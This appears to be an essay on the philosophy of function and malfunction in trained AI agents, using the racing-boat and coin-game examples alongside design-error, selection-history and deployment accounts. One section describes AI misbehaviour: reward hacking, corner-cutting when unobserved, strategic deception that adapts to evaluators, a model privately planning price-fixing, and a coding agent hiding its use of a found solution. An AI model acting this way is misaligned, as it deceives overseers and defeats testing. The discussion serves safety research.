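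By 2020 Dewhurst had come to think that even hardware faults are not miscomputations. For example, an AND gate is a circuit whose output is on only when both its inputs are on. If a physical change makes the gate so sensitive that one input is enough to turn the output on, it becomes an OR gate. Dewhurst says it still computes correctly, because it follows the rule in its new structure.

But if a thing's actual structure is the only standard, nothing can malfunction, since even a diseased heart does what its structure makes it do. Dewhurst avoids this result by granting that the altered gate is a malfunctioning component, even though it does not miscompute. His argument therefore applies only to what counts as computing, and leaves open whether something that computes can malfunction by another standard.

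*Miscomputing Individualistically* defends a rival definition of miscomputation as computing in a way that violates a computational norm. On this definition, a computer with a dead battery does not miscompute, because it is not computing. Dewhurst also discusses the philosopher Chris Tucker's proposal to compare what a system actually does with what it is supposed to do, given its history or its designer's intentions. Dewhurst accepts that a mismatch between the two explains what people usually call a miscomputation, so he and Tucker disagree mostly about whether to use that word for it.

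Dewhurst connects design errors to psychiatry by comparing them with Garson's developmental mismatches. On his reading, the brain of a child who stays aggressive after leaving an abusive home computes correctly but is now in the wrong environment. He would presumably agree with Garson about the gosling too.

### The boat and the coin agent as software

The boat fits this view well. Any copy of OpenAI's trained network would circle the lagoon, so no copy is worse than its type and none dysfunctions. OpenAI wanted the boat to win the race but rewarded it for scoring points, much as the programmer wanted multiplication but wrote addition.

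The same verdict applies to the coin agent, since every copy of it tends to run past the coin. Two copies of an agent that chooses its moves partly at random might have different luck on the same level, but they have the same capacity. The definition depends on capacity, as in the case of the missile that misses.

That leaves misfunction at the level of the type. Here we can compare the coin agent with a real alternative, the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained with the coin moved in 2 percent of the levels. Moving the coin, like switching to Hebrew in the faulty version of Word, is an unusual situation that makes one program fail much more often than a comparable one.

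The boat is a harder case. We can easily imagine an agent that finishes the course, but Floridi and colleagues require the better type to have the same function. Going in circles is not a side effect whether the boat's function is to score points or to race. In the first case it is how the boat scores so well, and in the second it is a failure to race. "Misfunction" is a reasonable word for the fires and collisions, but it does not really describe the main problem.

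All these verdicts treat a copy of the finished network as the token. If the token is instead each network that a training recipe produces, the tokens are no longer identical. A network that came out of training much worse than others from the same recipe would then be dysfunctional by Floridi and colleagues' own definition, and researchers have measured such differences between language models. The coin agents would not count as dysfunctional, but only because they happened to fail alike. Floridi and colleagues' claim that software *cannot* dysfunction depends on people copying programs exactly, and nobody can copy a training run exactly without also fixing its random numbers.

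### Does anyone control software so completely?

de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, attack the argument even for ordinary software. They find two assumptions in it. One is complete control, the idea that a software engineer determines everything the machine will do. The other is self-containedness, the idea that software is a separate unit that carries all this control within it.

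They reject complete control because modern software is too complex for any technique to reliably find every fault. They reject self-containedness because many other people and programs take part in creating and running software. As a result, they argue, software can perform badly without any hardware failure or design error. In a notice about the article, Understanding Software's *Publication* (2025), they add that there is often no single answer to what failed, why it failed and who could have anticipated it.

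The point about complexity is weaker than it seems, because a fault that nobody could have found may still be in the design. It may be unfair to blame the engineer for such a fault, but where a fault lies is a separate question from who deserves blame for it. Floridi and colleagues make the two easy to confuse when they describe design errors as errors for which "only the designer can be deemed responsible".

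The point about self-containedness is a more serious objection. If the result depends on other people's software, two identical copies can behave differently on two working machines. The equality $r(t_1) = r(t_2)$ then fails, and so does the argument that no copy can be worse than the rest. One could reply that the fault must be in the design of some other program. De Haas and Houkes partly invite this reply when they point out that, in the *EVE Online* case, Windows should not have allowed the update to delete such a file. Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025) object in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* that this only moves the responsibility from one group of software engineers to another.

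Both assumptions are even less plausible for a trained network. No engineer at OpenAI chose the boat's route, and nobody wrote "run right" into the coin agent. The developers controlled the reward, the training levels and the learning algorithm, and the policy came from all of these and some random numbers. One can still trace the boat's behaviour to a single choice, the decision to train on the game's score. This is harder with the coin agent, because the reward was right, the algorithm worked correctly, and the levels, though misleading, were also compatible with the intended goal.

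De Haas and Houkes show that software might malfunction, but to tell when it does, we need a standard other than the program's actual behaviour. In *An intentionalist understanding of software functions*, a 2026 paper listed on PhilPeople, de Haas defends one such standard, that a program's function is the effect its designer intended it to have on its surroundings. By this standard, the adding program and both agents fail to perform their functions.

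### Errors in systems that learn

Primiero, who co-wrote the 2013 and 2015 papers, has since revised the account for machine learning. Buda and colleagues divide a machine-learning system into a training sample, a training engine and a learned model. The sample is the data, and the engine is the process that learns from it. The engine includes settings that people choose, such as the learning rate and the loss function (the formula whose value training is meant to reduce). The learned model is the resulting network.

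The engine is ordinary software with an ordinary specification, but nobody wrote down what the learned model should do before it existed. Developers of traditional software find out what their clients need and then write a specification. Buda and colleagues compare training to an automatic version of this process, in which running the engine on the data produces the specification. They conclude that the learned model has no functional specification of its own and that we should always consider it together with the sample and engine that produced it.

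Faults in the data or the engine therefore count as design errors of the whole system. Buda and colleagues divide these errors into mistakes, where something is inconsistent, and failures, where something is missing. An example of a mistake is combining a loss function that requires probabilities with an output layer that can produce numbers above one. Leaving the batch size (the number of examples the network processes before each adjustment) unspecified is a failure, because the software may use an unsuitable default. Data can also be inconsistent or incomplete.

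The coin agent belongs under incomplete data, since its training levels contained no coins away from the end wall. The 2 percent result supports this diagnosis, because adding a few levels with coins elsewhere changed what the agent learned. The boat fits neither of Buda and colleagues' two kinds of design error, because OpenAI's reward measured the wrong thing but was consistent with the rest of the training and had nothing missing. It is still a design error in the general sense they start from, a mismatch between the function the designer intended and the specification the system implements.

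They also recognise errors that appear only in the finished system. An error of prediction is a mismatch between the model's output and the truth, as when a face-recognition system takes a man with feminine features for a woman. They consider such errors inevitable and give several reasons. A model learns from examples, so it gets only an approximation $\hat F(X)$ of the true function $F(X)$. The world also contains noise. If the true answer is

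$$Y = F(X) + \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ stands for influences that nobody can observe, then even a perfect grasp of $F$ will sometimes give the wrong answer. The lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve is called the Bayes error.

Buda and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that all supervised classification algorithms perform equally well on new inputs, on average across all possible datasets. This doesn't show that a model must make errors on its particular task, because nobody uses a model on all possible datasets. The argument from noise is sounder, but it doesn't show that the coin agent's failure was unavoidable, because the coin was on the screen and a better policy could have gone to it.

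An error of justification is a correct answer given for a bad reason. In a well-known example, researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from dogs, using photographs in which the wolves often stood in snow. The classifier learned to rely on the background. The researchers could see this even when it gave the right answer, because they used LIME, a technique that estimates which parts of an input led to an output.

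During training, the coin agent found coins by running right, just as the classifier found wolves by finding snow. Moving the coin made this hidden error obvious. Buda and colleagues would therefore say that something was already wrong with the agent while its score was excellent. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* instead describes the system as correctly following an objective until its surroundings changed.

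This is only partly the view that every malfunction is a design error. The snowy photographs and the fixed coin were faults in the sample, so both cases begin with design errors. But Buda and colleagues explicitly call errors of justification malfunctions, and a system might make an error of prediction when nobody has designed anything badly. That case is very close to Turing's inductive machine, whose errors of conclusion later writers left out when they spoke of design instead.

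The missing specification also causes a difficulty for their account. If a learned model's only specification is whatever training produced, the coin agent's specification is "run right", and it meets this. Calling its behaviour an error requires an outside standard, such as the truth about wolves or the reward on new levels. Buda and colleagues add a second account, in which users' requirements help to set the standard. A thing can also have a function without a written specification, as the heart does.

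### Specification bugs

Engineers who test safety-critical systems hold a more moderate version of the view. Yoav Hollander is a founder and the chief technology officer of Foretellix, which helps other companies test self-driving vehicles. In *Spec bugs*, Hollander (2025) defines a spec bug as a failure of the stated requirements to capture what people actually want. His favourite example is a delivery robot that stood still and blocked a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the pavement. Nobody had written a requirement against it, probably because nobody had thought a robot doing nothing could be dangerous.

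Hollander lists the boat among the cases that good testing could mostly fix. Testers would repeatedly search for bad shortcuts and penalise them automatically. He expects the agent to generalise correctly from these penalties in many cases. He bases this claim on experience in his industry and reports no experiment.

He states his view more fully in *When is misalignment just a bug?* (Foretellix, July 2026), where he argues that many, though not all, alignment failures in deployed systems have the structure of bugs. He imagines a future medical system, Med-AI, which diagnoses patients, manages their treatment and calls in a human doctor when necessary, and he describes six ways it could be misaligned.

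| Case | What Med-AI does | How Hollander treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward misspecification | Marks borderline symptoms as "resolved" because this earns more reward and nobody ruled it out | A simple spec bug; add the missing requirement |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Takes care when a doctor is present and cuts corners otherwise | A gap in coverage; include severe cases with no doctor present |
| Motivated reasoning | Prescribes an overpriced treatment that the reward favours, with a clinical rationale it "means" | Bug-like, but unclear how far the system "knows" |
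| Knowing reward-satisfaction | Cuts corners against rules it normally obeys, without hiding it | Bug-like, and open to measurement |
| Partial hiding | Cuts corners and conceals it where it expects a check | Often possible to catch by testing many unexpected situations |
| Strategic deception | Pursues an unintended objective over time and adapts to the tests themselves | Outside the bug-like group |

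The doctor case has the same structure as the coin agent. During training, the cases with a doctor present were also the more severe ones. Med-AI learned to be careful when a doctor was there, although its developers wanted it to be careful when the patient was very ill. The reward was correct, but both rules fit the training data. Hollander proposes treating severity and supervision as separate dimensions, and training and testing on every combination of them. Langosco and colleagues did much the same when they separated the coin from the end wall, with good results. But they knew which two things to separate. A developer who has never thought of supervision as a dimension will not vary it, and Hollander himself stresses that nobody can list all spec bugs in advance.

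He distinguishes spec bugs from implementation bugs. In an implementation bug, the developers stated the requirement clearly, but training covered too few variants of it or later training weakened what the model had learned. If Med-AI misses a rare disease because the disease was not in its training data, that is an implementation bug and a capability failure, so he does not count it as misalignment.

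The coin agent's failure could be classed as either an implementation bug or a spec bug. "Collect the coin" was a clear requirement, and training covered too few variants of it, which fits the definition of an implementation bug. But Hollander says in his slides that engineers who train a driving system to imitate people start with almost no specification, and that the scenarios and checks they add later effectively become the specification. If the coin agent's training levels were part of its specification in this sense, the missing levels were a spec bug. Either way, the developers have something to fix, which is probably why Hollander does not worry much about the distinction.

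Hollander exempts strategic deception because testing works only if a system's behaviour under test is evidence of its behaviour elsewhere. If Med-AI can recognise a test and behave well during it, a clean result might mean that it is safe, that the testers can't find its faults, or that it is deceiving them. Hollander thinks fixing the ordinary bugs makes these possibilities easier to tell apart, but he does not think it removes the danger, so he also wants monitoring and containment.

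Hollander applies his six cases to Anthropic's published document on the safety testing of its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while warning that the fit is tentative. He finds no clear example of the two simplest cases. In a business simulation, a model refused in writing to join a price-fixing scheme while privately planning to match the cartel's prices. In another test, a coding agent found a finished solution in the project's history and used it without mentioning this in its report. Hollander classes the coding example as partial hiding. Anthropic's automated monitoring found no long-term strategic deception, though he points out that behaviour and stated reasoning become weaker evidence once a model adapts to its evaluators.

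In the LessWrong discussion of *When is misalignment just a bug*, a reader doubted that testing helps much against a capable deceiver. The reader argued that past a certain level of ability, the only difference between situations that matters is whether the system is being evaluated, and evaluators can hardly vary that. Hollander agreed that testing a finished system would not be enough. But he thought that training probably builds up deception gradually, so developers could search saved versions of the model for an early one that behaves differently when it seems to be unobserved. He conceded that this fails if deception arises all at once through the model's reasoning, or if even the early versions can recognise the test.

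These reasons explain why deception is hard to detect, but they do not show that it has a different origin from the other five cases. A hidden objective might come from a gap in the training data, just as Med-AI's reliance on the doctor did, and every copy of the network would then share that objective. Floridi and colleagues would have to call that a design error too. Hollander's later advice also supports this reading. In *V and V takes on pacing the frontier*, a sequel prompted by security incidents at OpenAI and elsewhere, he recommends going back to the point where development went wrong, trying a better solution from there and checking that it holds up under heavy training pressure. Strategic deception could therefore be a design error in origin, even if developers cannot rely on ordinary testing to find it.

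## The view that training gives a system functions it can fail to perform

A heart has the function of pumping blood, although nobody wrote a specification for it. Some philosophers think trained networks get functions in a similar way. Training repeatedly adjusts a network and keeps the adjustments that improve its score, so the parts of the finished network are there because of what they did during training. If this gives the parts functions, a network can fail to do what it is supposed to do, even if every copy fails in the same way.

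### Functions from a history of selection

The etiological account of function, which Wakefield and Garson both accept, comes mainly from the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) quotes a definition that Neander gave in 1991. Roughly, a part's function is to do what parts of that type did for the organism's ancestors, if doing it helped them pass on their genes and so led natural selection to favour the genes behind the part.

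Because the definition concerns what earlier parts did, a part can have a function that it is unable to perform. A damaged pineal gland that secretes no melatonin still has the function of secreting it. The main rival, the systemic account, identifies a part's function with its contribution to some complex activity of the whole system, so it has trouble explaining how the damaged gland still has that function. Some of its defenders therefore treat malfunction as whatever is statistically unusual. This would not help much with trained networks, because a faulty copy that behaves like all the others is not unusual.

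Parts can also lose old functions. Penguin flippers and the tiny wings of emus descend from forelimbs that natural selection shaped for flight, but a penguin that cannot fly has nothing wrong with it. Some versions of the account therefore use only recent selection to determine a part's function.

Neander's definition mentions genes, so taken literally it gives no functions to anything an animal learns. Garson has proposed a looser version, which Roloff describes in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* while defending Millikan's theory against Garson's objections. In this version, selection can happen without reproduction, as long as some members of a population persist and others disappear because of what they do. Connections between brain cells can compete in this way, and so can behaviours that an animal keeps because they brought a reward.

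The philosopher Nicholas Shea also extends the account to learning. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) lists the three processes that he thinks can set a standard of success: natural selection, a contribution to the system's own persistence, and learning from feedback. An outcome counts as a success if past outcomes of that kind helped create or reinforce the behaviour. A dog that learned to sit because sitting brought biscuits succeeds when it sits and gets a biscuit.

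### Whether training is selection

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply the account to language models. They give a particular arrangement of a network's weights (its parameters) the function of doing whatever it did to reduce the loss during training. Unlike evolution, where mutations are random, training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. They do not think this difference matters, because both processes establish a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of it.

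They are probably right about direction, since the idea of selection for an effect doesn't require the variations to be blind. The competitors are harder to identify, because natural selection works on many organisms at once, while developers usually adjust a single network. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) places the competition inside the network, where the random initial weights provide the variation and training amplifies useful patterns among them. This is partly a metaphor, because training also creates new patterns.

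Reinforcement learning fits the account better. The agent tries various moves partly by chance, and training makes the moves that turned out well more likely. In its simplest form, the rule for adjusting the parameters $\theta$ is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$, $a_t$ is the move the agent made, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the agent would make it. $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment, and $A_t$ measures how much better the outcome was than expected. If $A_t$ is positive, the move becomes more likely in that situation, and the alternatives become less likely because the probabilities must add up to one. The moves therefore compete, much as an animal's rewarded and unrewarded behaviours do.

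The account can also apply to parts inside a network. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, discuss Othello-GPT, a model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers found patterns of activity inside the model that encode whether each square is empty, the current player's or the opponent's. When they changed the encoding of a square from "yours" to "mine", the model's predictions changed to suit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that training kept these internal states because tracking the board helped to predict legal moves, and that tracking the board is therefore the states' function, although the training objective was only to predict moves.

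### Both agents do what training selected

Neander's definition needs only small changes to apply to a trained agent. The function of a component or disposition is what it did during training that raised the reward and so caused training to keep it.

By this standard, the agent steering the boat performs its function, because training made it better at hitting the targets that earned points. OpenAI wanted it to finish the race, but the definition does not depend on what the designer wants. If some of the agent's weights were corrupted, so that it mistimed its turns, drifted out of the lagoon and happened to finish the race, it would be dysfunctional even though it had done what OpenAI wanted.

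The coin agent is the more surprising case. In every training level, running right brought the agent to the coin, so training reinforced the disposition to run right. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent kept running right, as it had been rewarded for doing, but in surroundings where the result was bad. This looks like an environmental mismatch, as in Wakefield's example of a taste for sugar. If so, the standard example of learned-goal divergence involves no dysfunction.

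The etiological account also treats the failure of the agent that followed its partner round the coloured spheres as a mismatch between its training and its surroundings. Following the partner earned rewards until Shah and colleagues swapped in a bot that went the wrong way. In another test, they turned the agent's view upside down. Training had not prepared the agent for that either, so this failure also looks like a mismatch. Shah and colleagues wanted to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill, but the etiological account does not make that distinction.

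### What the reward depended on

One could reply that training selected for getting the coin and that running right was only a means to it. The philosopher Elliott Sober drew the relevant distinction with a toy that sorts balls through holes of different sizes. If all the smallest balls are green, only green balls reach the bottom, but the toy selects them for being small, because their colour doesn't affect how it works.

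Philosophers of mind have long faced this difficulty. A frog catches flies by snapping at small, dark, moving things. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) discusses Jerry Fodor's complaint that if all and only flies are small, dark flying things, biology seems to provide no way to determine whether the frog's mechanism is for catching flies or for catching small, dark flying things. The coin agent raises the same problem, because reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end coincided throughout its training.

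But the coin case is easier in one respect, because the researchers knew that the reward came only from the coin. If a training level had contained no coin, running to its end would have brought no reward. Under Neander's definition, the function is the effect that *caused* the selection, and here that effect was getting the coin. So the reply is right about what the reward depended on.

It does not follow that the agent is dysfunctional, because a function may hold only in certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia allows for this by describing a malfunctioning part as one that fails to do something in a situation where its function is to do it. The coin agent's training fits at least three descriptions of its function.

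| What the disposition is for | What happens when the coin moves | Dysfunction? |
|---|---|---|
| Running right | It still runs right | No |
| Getting the coin when it is at the end | The condition no longer holds | No |
| Getting the coin wherever it is | It runs past the coin | Yes |

Only the last description makes the agent dysfunctional, and the agent's history supports it least. A function is supposed to be something that earlier instances of the trait did, but no part of the network ever earned a reward by steering toward a coin in the middle of a level, because there were no such coins in training.

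No situation repeats exactly, so a function that covered only the levels the agent had already seen would exclude every new level. A reasonable compromise is to extend the function along the dimensions that varied during training. The layout of the obstacles varied across 100,000 levels but the position of the coin did not, so training selected for getting past unfamiliar arrangements of obstacles but not for finding the coin elsewhere. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the levels, training could also select for finding it in other positions. If corrupted weights made an agent trained on those levels run past coins, it would have a dysfunction, even if it behaved exactly like the original agent.

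Neander's rule that only a part's most proximal function counts supports the same conclusion. The coin agent's disposition has to move the character to the right before it can do anything else, and it does this very well.

The coin agent can still make a mistake without being broken. Suppose a healthy frog snaps at a small pellet. If its visual mechanism has the function of detecting flies, it has registered a fly where there is none, but it does not need a vet. The coin agent's critic is in a similar position. Its estimates of the reward ahead still peaked just before the end wall when the coin was somewhere else. Those estimates were false, and one can say so without claiming that anything in the critic had failed. (Neander's own later view was that the corresponding state in toads represents small, dark, moving things, as Goldstein and Levinstein report. On that view a pellet would not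 even count as a mistake.)

### Damage to trained components

A trained network is dysfunctional in this sense only if it contains a component that training kept for some job and that can no longer do that job. Suppose a disk fault changed a few weights in a stored copy of Othello-GPT, and the network began to register the opponent's pieces as its own. The board-tracking component would then be dysfunctional in the same sense as the damaged pineal gland. The researchers who switched squares inside the network deliberately produced a brief version of this failure.

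Compression could do similar damage. Developers often round a network's weights so that it uses less memory and costs less to run. Rounding does not favour one behaviour over another, so if it ruins a useful component, the component loses its ability but keeps its function. This conclusion clearly conflicts with the view of Floridi and colleagues, who compare each copy with others of its type. If a developer released a million copies of the compressed network, all with the same fault, every copy would be dysfunctional by the etiological standard, even though none would be worse than the rest.

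Fine-tuning, which means training a finished network further on a narrower set of examples, is harder to judge because it is itself a kind of selection. Developers might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, then fine-tune it to write code and find that it stops refusing. If the fine-tuning rewarded it for complying with dangerous requests, training selected against refusal, and refusal is no longer one of the model's functions, just as flight is no longer a function of an emu's wings. But if the coding examples contained no dangerous requests and the refusals disappeared as a side effect of other changes, nothing selected against refusing, and it makes sense to call the loss a dysfunction.

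Even this depends on how long a function lasts after selection for it stops. If only recent selection counts, enough training on code would eventually end the function of refusing, whatever caused the refusals to disappear. Schwartz suggests, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, that a trait keeps its function during a pause in selection if it is still useful. For an animal, "useful" means good for survival and reproduction, but for a model it could mean useful for the old training objective or for the new one, and the etiological account does not settle which.

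The account also limits which parts of a system can be at fault. SayCan, one of the systems that Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss, uses a language model to break instructions into steps for a robot. Its developers did not train the language model on whether the robot's actions succeeded. If the robot fails because the plan was impractical, the language model has not failed at anything that training selected it to do. A model such as RT-2 is different, because its developers trained it further to turn images and instructions into successful actions. In a 2026 post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that newer agents combine language models with memory, search and other tools, and suggest that different components may acquire content through different histories. The components would then acquire their functions through different histories too.

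### By-products of training

Training also leaves behind traits that it did not select for. A weight that makes no difference to the score stays close to its random starting value because training does not consistently raise or lower it. Each weight also affects many behaviours, so an adjustment that improves one can change others, including behaviour in situations that never came up in training. Like the thumping noise of the heart, these by-products have no function, so they cannot fail to perform one.

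The coin agent did something like this when Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the end wall. It kept running right, although nothing beyond the wall had ever earned a reward. Its tendency to ignore coins in the middle of a level is also a by-product, since the training levels had no coins there. The boat's fires and collisions in the lagoon are probably by-products too, unless ramming other boats helped it reach the targets.

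On this view, a hidden objective is not itself a dysfunction, however dangerous it is, which is a little uncomfortable. Hollander's imaginary medical system, for example, conceals an unintended objective. If pursuing that objective raised the reward during training, the pursuit has a function and performs it. If the objective merely accompanied something else that raised the reward, it has no function to fail at. The objective could still cause a dysfunction elsewhere. If training had selected a mechanism for accurate reporting and the hidden objective stopped it from working, the reporting mechanism would be dysfunctional.

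Developers have a better chance than biologists of telling functions from by-products, because they can run training again. They could remove a trait from a saved early version of the network and see whether the score falls and whether further training restores the trait. If neither happens, the trait was probably a by-product. The test would not be conclusive, since a network may have several ways of doing the same job.

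### Objections from language models

The boat and the coin agent learned in the worlds where they acted, but language models learn mainly from text. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, presents this as a challenge to the view that training gives such models representations of the world. According to the paper, the models have serious difficulty meeting the requirement of a selection history. It concludes that after a model's initial training on text, its internal states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects these states toward what people believe.

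Coelho Mollo and Millière draw a more generous conclusion from fine-tuning. They imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and always choose the more accurate one. Training then makes that kind of answer more likely and keeps internal states that help produce it. Since accuracy depends on how the world is, they argue, those states acquire the function of tracking it. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, replies that it would be odd if such a marginal procedure made the difference between having content and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a procedure can add little to a model's ability and still change what counts as success for the model. Their answer is good, at least for functions, because Neander's definition sets no minimum amount of selection.

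The disagreement over truth and belief has the same form as the one over the coin and the wall, and in both cases it helps to ask what the reward depended on. The coin agent's reward depended directly on the coin, while the language model's depends on a judge's verdict. Where the judges share a false belief, training will favour answers that repeat it. The paper therefore seems right that the model's most proximal function is to match what the judges believe. A model that repeats their errors would be like the boat, which did well at what earned points. One could still describe truth as a more distant function, because judges mostly approve of accurate answers when they know the facts. Even then, Neander's rule about proximal functions would count against calling the model dysfunctional when it merely repeats a popular mistake.

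Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, accepts that training involves genuine selection but argues that a language model borrows its connection with the world from the people who rate its answers. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so the animal that detects flies is also the one that needs to catch them to survive. A language model receives only a score from raters who know the world. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. They soon use words such as "outside" differently, because going outside there can kill them, but the model still recommends a walk in the fresh air.

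This is a serious objection to the claim that the model's words refer to anything, but a weaker one to the claim that the model has functions. The advice about fresh air looks like one more environmental mismatch, and calling it a mismatch requires some standard that the advice used to meet. A standard does not have to come from the system's own needs. Shepherds chose which dogs to breed, and herding sheep is plausibly a function of a sheepdog's instincts even though the shepherd gets most of the benefit. If only living things with something at stake had functions, neither the boat nor the coin agent could ever be dysfunctional, even with half its weights corrupted.

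Another objection is that a system's functions should not depend on its history. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses the philosopher Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact physical copy of a person with none of the person's past, as a challenge to such accounts. Coelho Mollo and Millière construct a version for AI, in which an untrained model has by chance exactly the same weights as a trained one. They accept that its internal states would have no functions, so nothing it did would count as correct or incorrect. By the same reasoning, an accidental twin of the coin agent could not malfunction. An engineer who compared the two agents' weights would find no difference and might reasonably wonder what the word "dysfunction" adds. The etiological theorist can answer that such coincidences practically never happen, and that even brief training would start to give the twin functions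 of its own. This answer is adequate for practice, but it means that a dysfunction cannot be identified from a network's weights alone.

### Functions derived from the training procedure

The functions discussed so far come from what training selected in the network itself. Millikan's theory adds another source of functions, which Roloff defends against Garson's complaint that it is ad hoc. Some mechanisms have a relational function, meaning they are supposed to produce something that bears a certain relation to something else. In Millikan's example, the mechanism that arranges the pigments in a chameleon's skin has the function of matching the skin to whatever the animal is sitting on. If the chameleon sits on something green, the mechanism acquires the more specific function of turning the skin green, even if no ancestor had to match that shade.

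The product of such a mechanism can inherit a function. A bee that has found nectar to the southeast performs a dance that sends other bees in that direction. That dance may be new, with no history of selection, but the mechanism behind it has the functions of producing a suitable dance, directing other bees to the nectar by means of it, and so bringing nectar home. The dance inherits the last two of these functions. It is supposed to send bees southeast, and it fails if they go north. Roloff adds the condition that the mechanism must have produced the item in roughly the normal way, but thinks that even learning mechanisms under the influence of drugs can meet it.

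On this view, an AI's training procedure would be the counterpart of the bee's dance-producing mechanism. The procedure's relational function is to produce a policy that suits whatever reward the developers supply, and the policy inherits the function of earning that reward. The boat still performs its function. But the coin agent's policy would now have the function of getting coins, because the reward was for coins, even though no part of the network ever found a coin in the middle of a level. The lack of such successes in its history would therefore no longer be a reason to deny that it is dysfunctional.

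Whether the coin agent's policy falls short depends on the relation that the training procedure is supposed to produce. The policy meets the standard if it only has to earn high rewards in the training levels, but falls short if it has to earn them in new levels too, as brown skin does on a green leaf. The formula for adjusting the parameters doesn't determine which standard applies, because it uses only rewards from training. People keep using such procedures in large part because the resulting agents often work in situations they have not met before. If that reason sets the standard, the coin agent has failed to do something it was supposed to do. But the standard then comes from what people want a training procedure for, rather than from the rewards alone.

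## The view that purpose is set by the people who deploy and use the system

A simpler view leaves out training. A kettle is for boiling water because people make, sell and use kettles to boil water, and an AI system may get its purpose in the same way. The boat's function would then be to race, whatever OpenAI rewarded it for.

### Deployment functions

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (Williams, 2026) develops this view as an alternative to etiological functions. Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, presented the paper at a European Society for Philosophy and Psychology meeting in July 2026 (ESPP, 2026). Metasemantics studies what gives a word or an internal state its meaning. Functions are relevant because, on many theories, a state can misrepresent something only if it has a function it can fail to perform.

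An AI system has a deployment function to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. Developers may have trained a chatbot to predict the next word, but if a company deploys it to answer factual questions, answering them is its function. If a system has the function $G$, and a component contributes to $G$ by doing $F$, then the component has the function of doing $F$. Suppose part of the chatbot's network tracks which country a question is about, and this makes the answers more accurate. Tracking the country is then that part's function, even if nobody knows the part exists.

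Williams defends this last claim against an objection from Hurshman's *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024). Hurshman argues that intentions cannot give functions to the parts of an opaque network, because the engineers have no beliefs about what those parts do. Manganini's doctoral thesis, *Bias and Miscomputation* (University of Milan, 2026), describes a broader version of the objection that applies to whole systems. It starts from Houkes and Vermaas's theory that people can give an artefact a function only if they have suitable beliefs about how it does its job. Developers of an opaque network lack these beliefs, so Hurshman concludes that the network can have a function only through its history of training and selection.

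Williams replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater, partly because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans did not know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive the sea, and the minerals help it do so by forming plates. Williams therefore concludes that forming plates was the minerals' function.

If you accept that verdict, people can give a part a function without knowing what it does. The example is weaker evidence that history is irrelevant. Roman builders presumably kept using mixtures that had lasted, so an etiological theorist could also say that the minerals were there because of their effect. Williams would say that the minerals had a function even in the first batch anyone poured, while the etiological theorist would not assign one until someone repeated the recipe because it had worked.

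The broader version of Hurshman's objection requires too much knowledge. Long before people understood heat, they had good reason to expect a kettle to boil water because earlier kettles had. Hurshman replies in effect that this kind of justification is weak for opaque algorithms, calling it "fragile with respect to moves across contexts" in a passage that Manganini quotes. The coin agent supports his point, since its success in training seemed good evidence that it collected coins, until someone moved the coin. This is a strong reason to distrust such agents in new situations, but people can still want an agent to work there, and it can still fail to do what they want.

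### What the account is supposed to explain

One of Williams's three requirements for a theory of function in this area is normativity, meaning that a thing can have a function it is failing to perform, as a damaged pineal gland does. The systemic account has trouble with such cases. Williams keeps its idea that a part's function is a contribution, but ties the contribution to what people want from the whole system. Because the chatbot is supposed to answer correctly, a part that stops making its characteristic contribution is malfunctioning rather than just taking on a different role.

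The theory must also allow for misrepresentation. If the part that tracks countries registers Austria when the question is about Australia, it has failed to carry the information it is supposed to, and Williams would say its state misrepresents the question.

Etiological functions also meet both of these requirements, and Williams claims an advantage only on the remaining one, relevance to explanation. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, look for representations because they want to predict failures, correct bad behaviour and make models more useful. They usually care about the task people use a model for now, which may differ from the task that shaped it in training. Deployment functions depend on current use, not on whether a network got its weights from training or by accident, so the coin agent's accidental twin could malfunction once someone deployed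 it.

This advantage is partial. You need to know that people wanted coins to judge whether the coin agent has failed, but that doesn't help you predict where it will run when the coin moves. For that, you need to know about its training levels. Interpretability researchers want both to identify failures and to predict behaviour. The Pioneer Centre for AI's *Functions and Representations in AI Systems*, a Danish research programme that includes Williams, still lists the extent to which the intentions of users and designers shape the functions of components as an open question.

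### Whole systems and their parts

The boat and the coin agent both fail to perform a deployment function, so both malfunction. They also malfunction by de Haas's standard, which is whether a system does what its designer intended. On Williams's view, a specification error is one possible cause of malfunction.

The account also clearly defines the coin agent's proper environment as whatever range of levels people want it to handle. That range includes levels with the coin in the middle, so the agent's failure there is not a mismatch.

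But people can want several things from one agent. Langosco and colleagues also built theirs to study how learned goals go wrong, and it works very well for that purpose. Designing, deploying or using a system for a purpose is enough to give it that function, so the coin agent has both functions but performs only the second.

That condition may be too broad. Under it, a chatbot that someone uses to predict lottery numbers acquires that function and malfunctions whenever its prediction is wrong. Manganini describes more cautious theorists who exclude such "phantom functions" by requiring that at least some things of the relevant type can do the job, or that the people involved have good reason to intend them for it.

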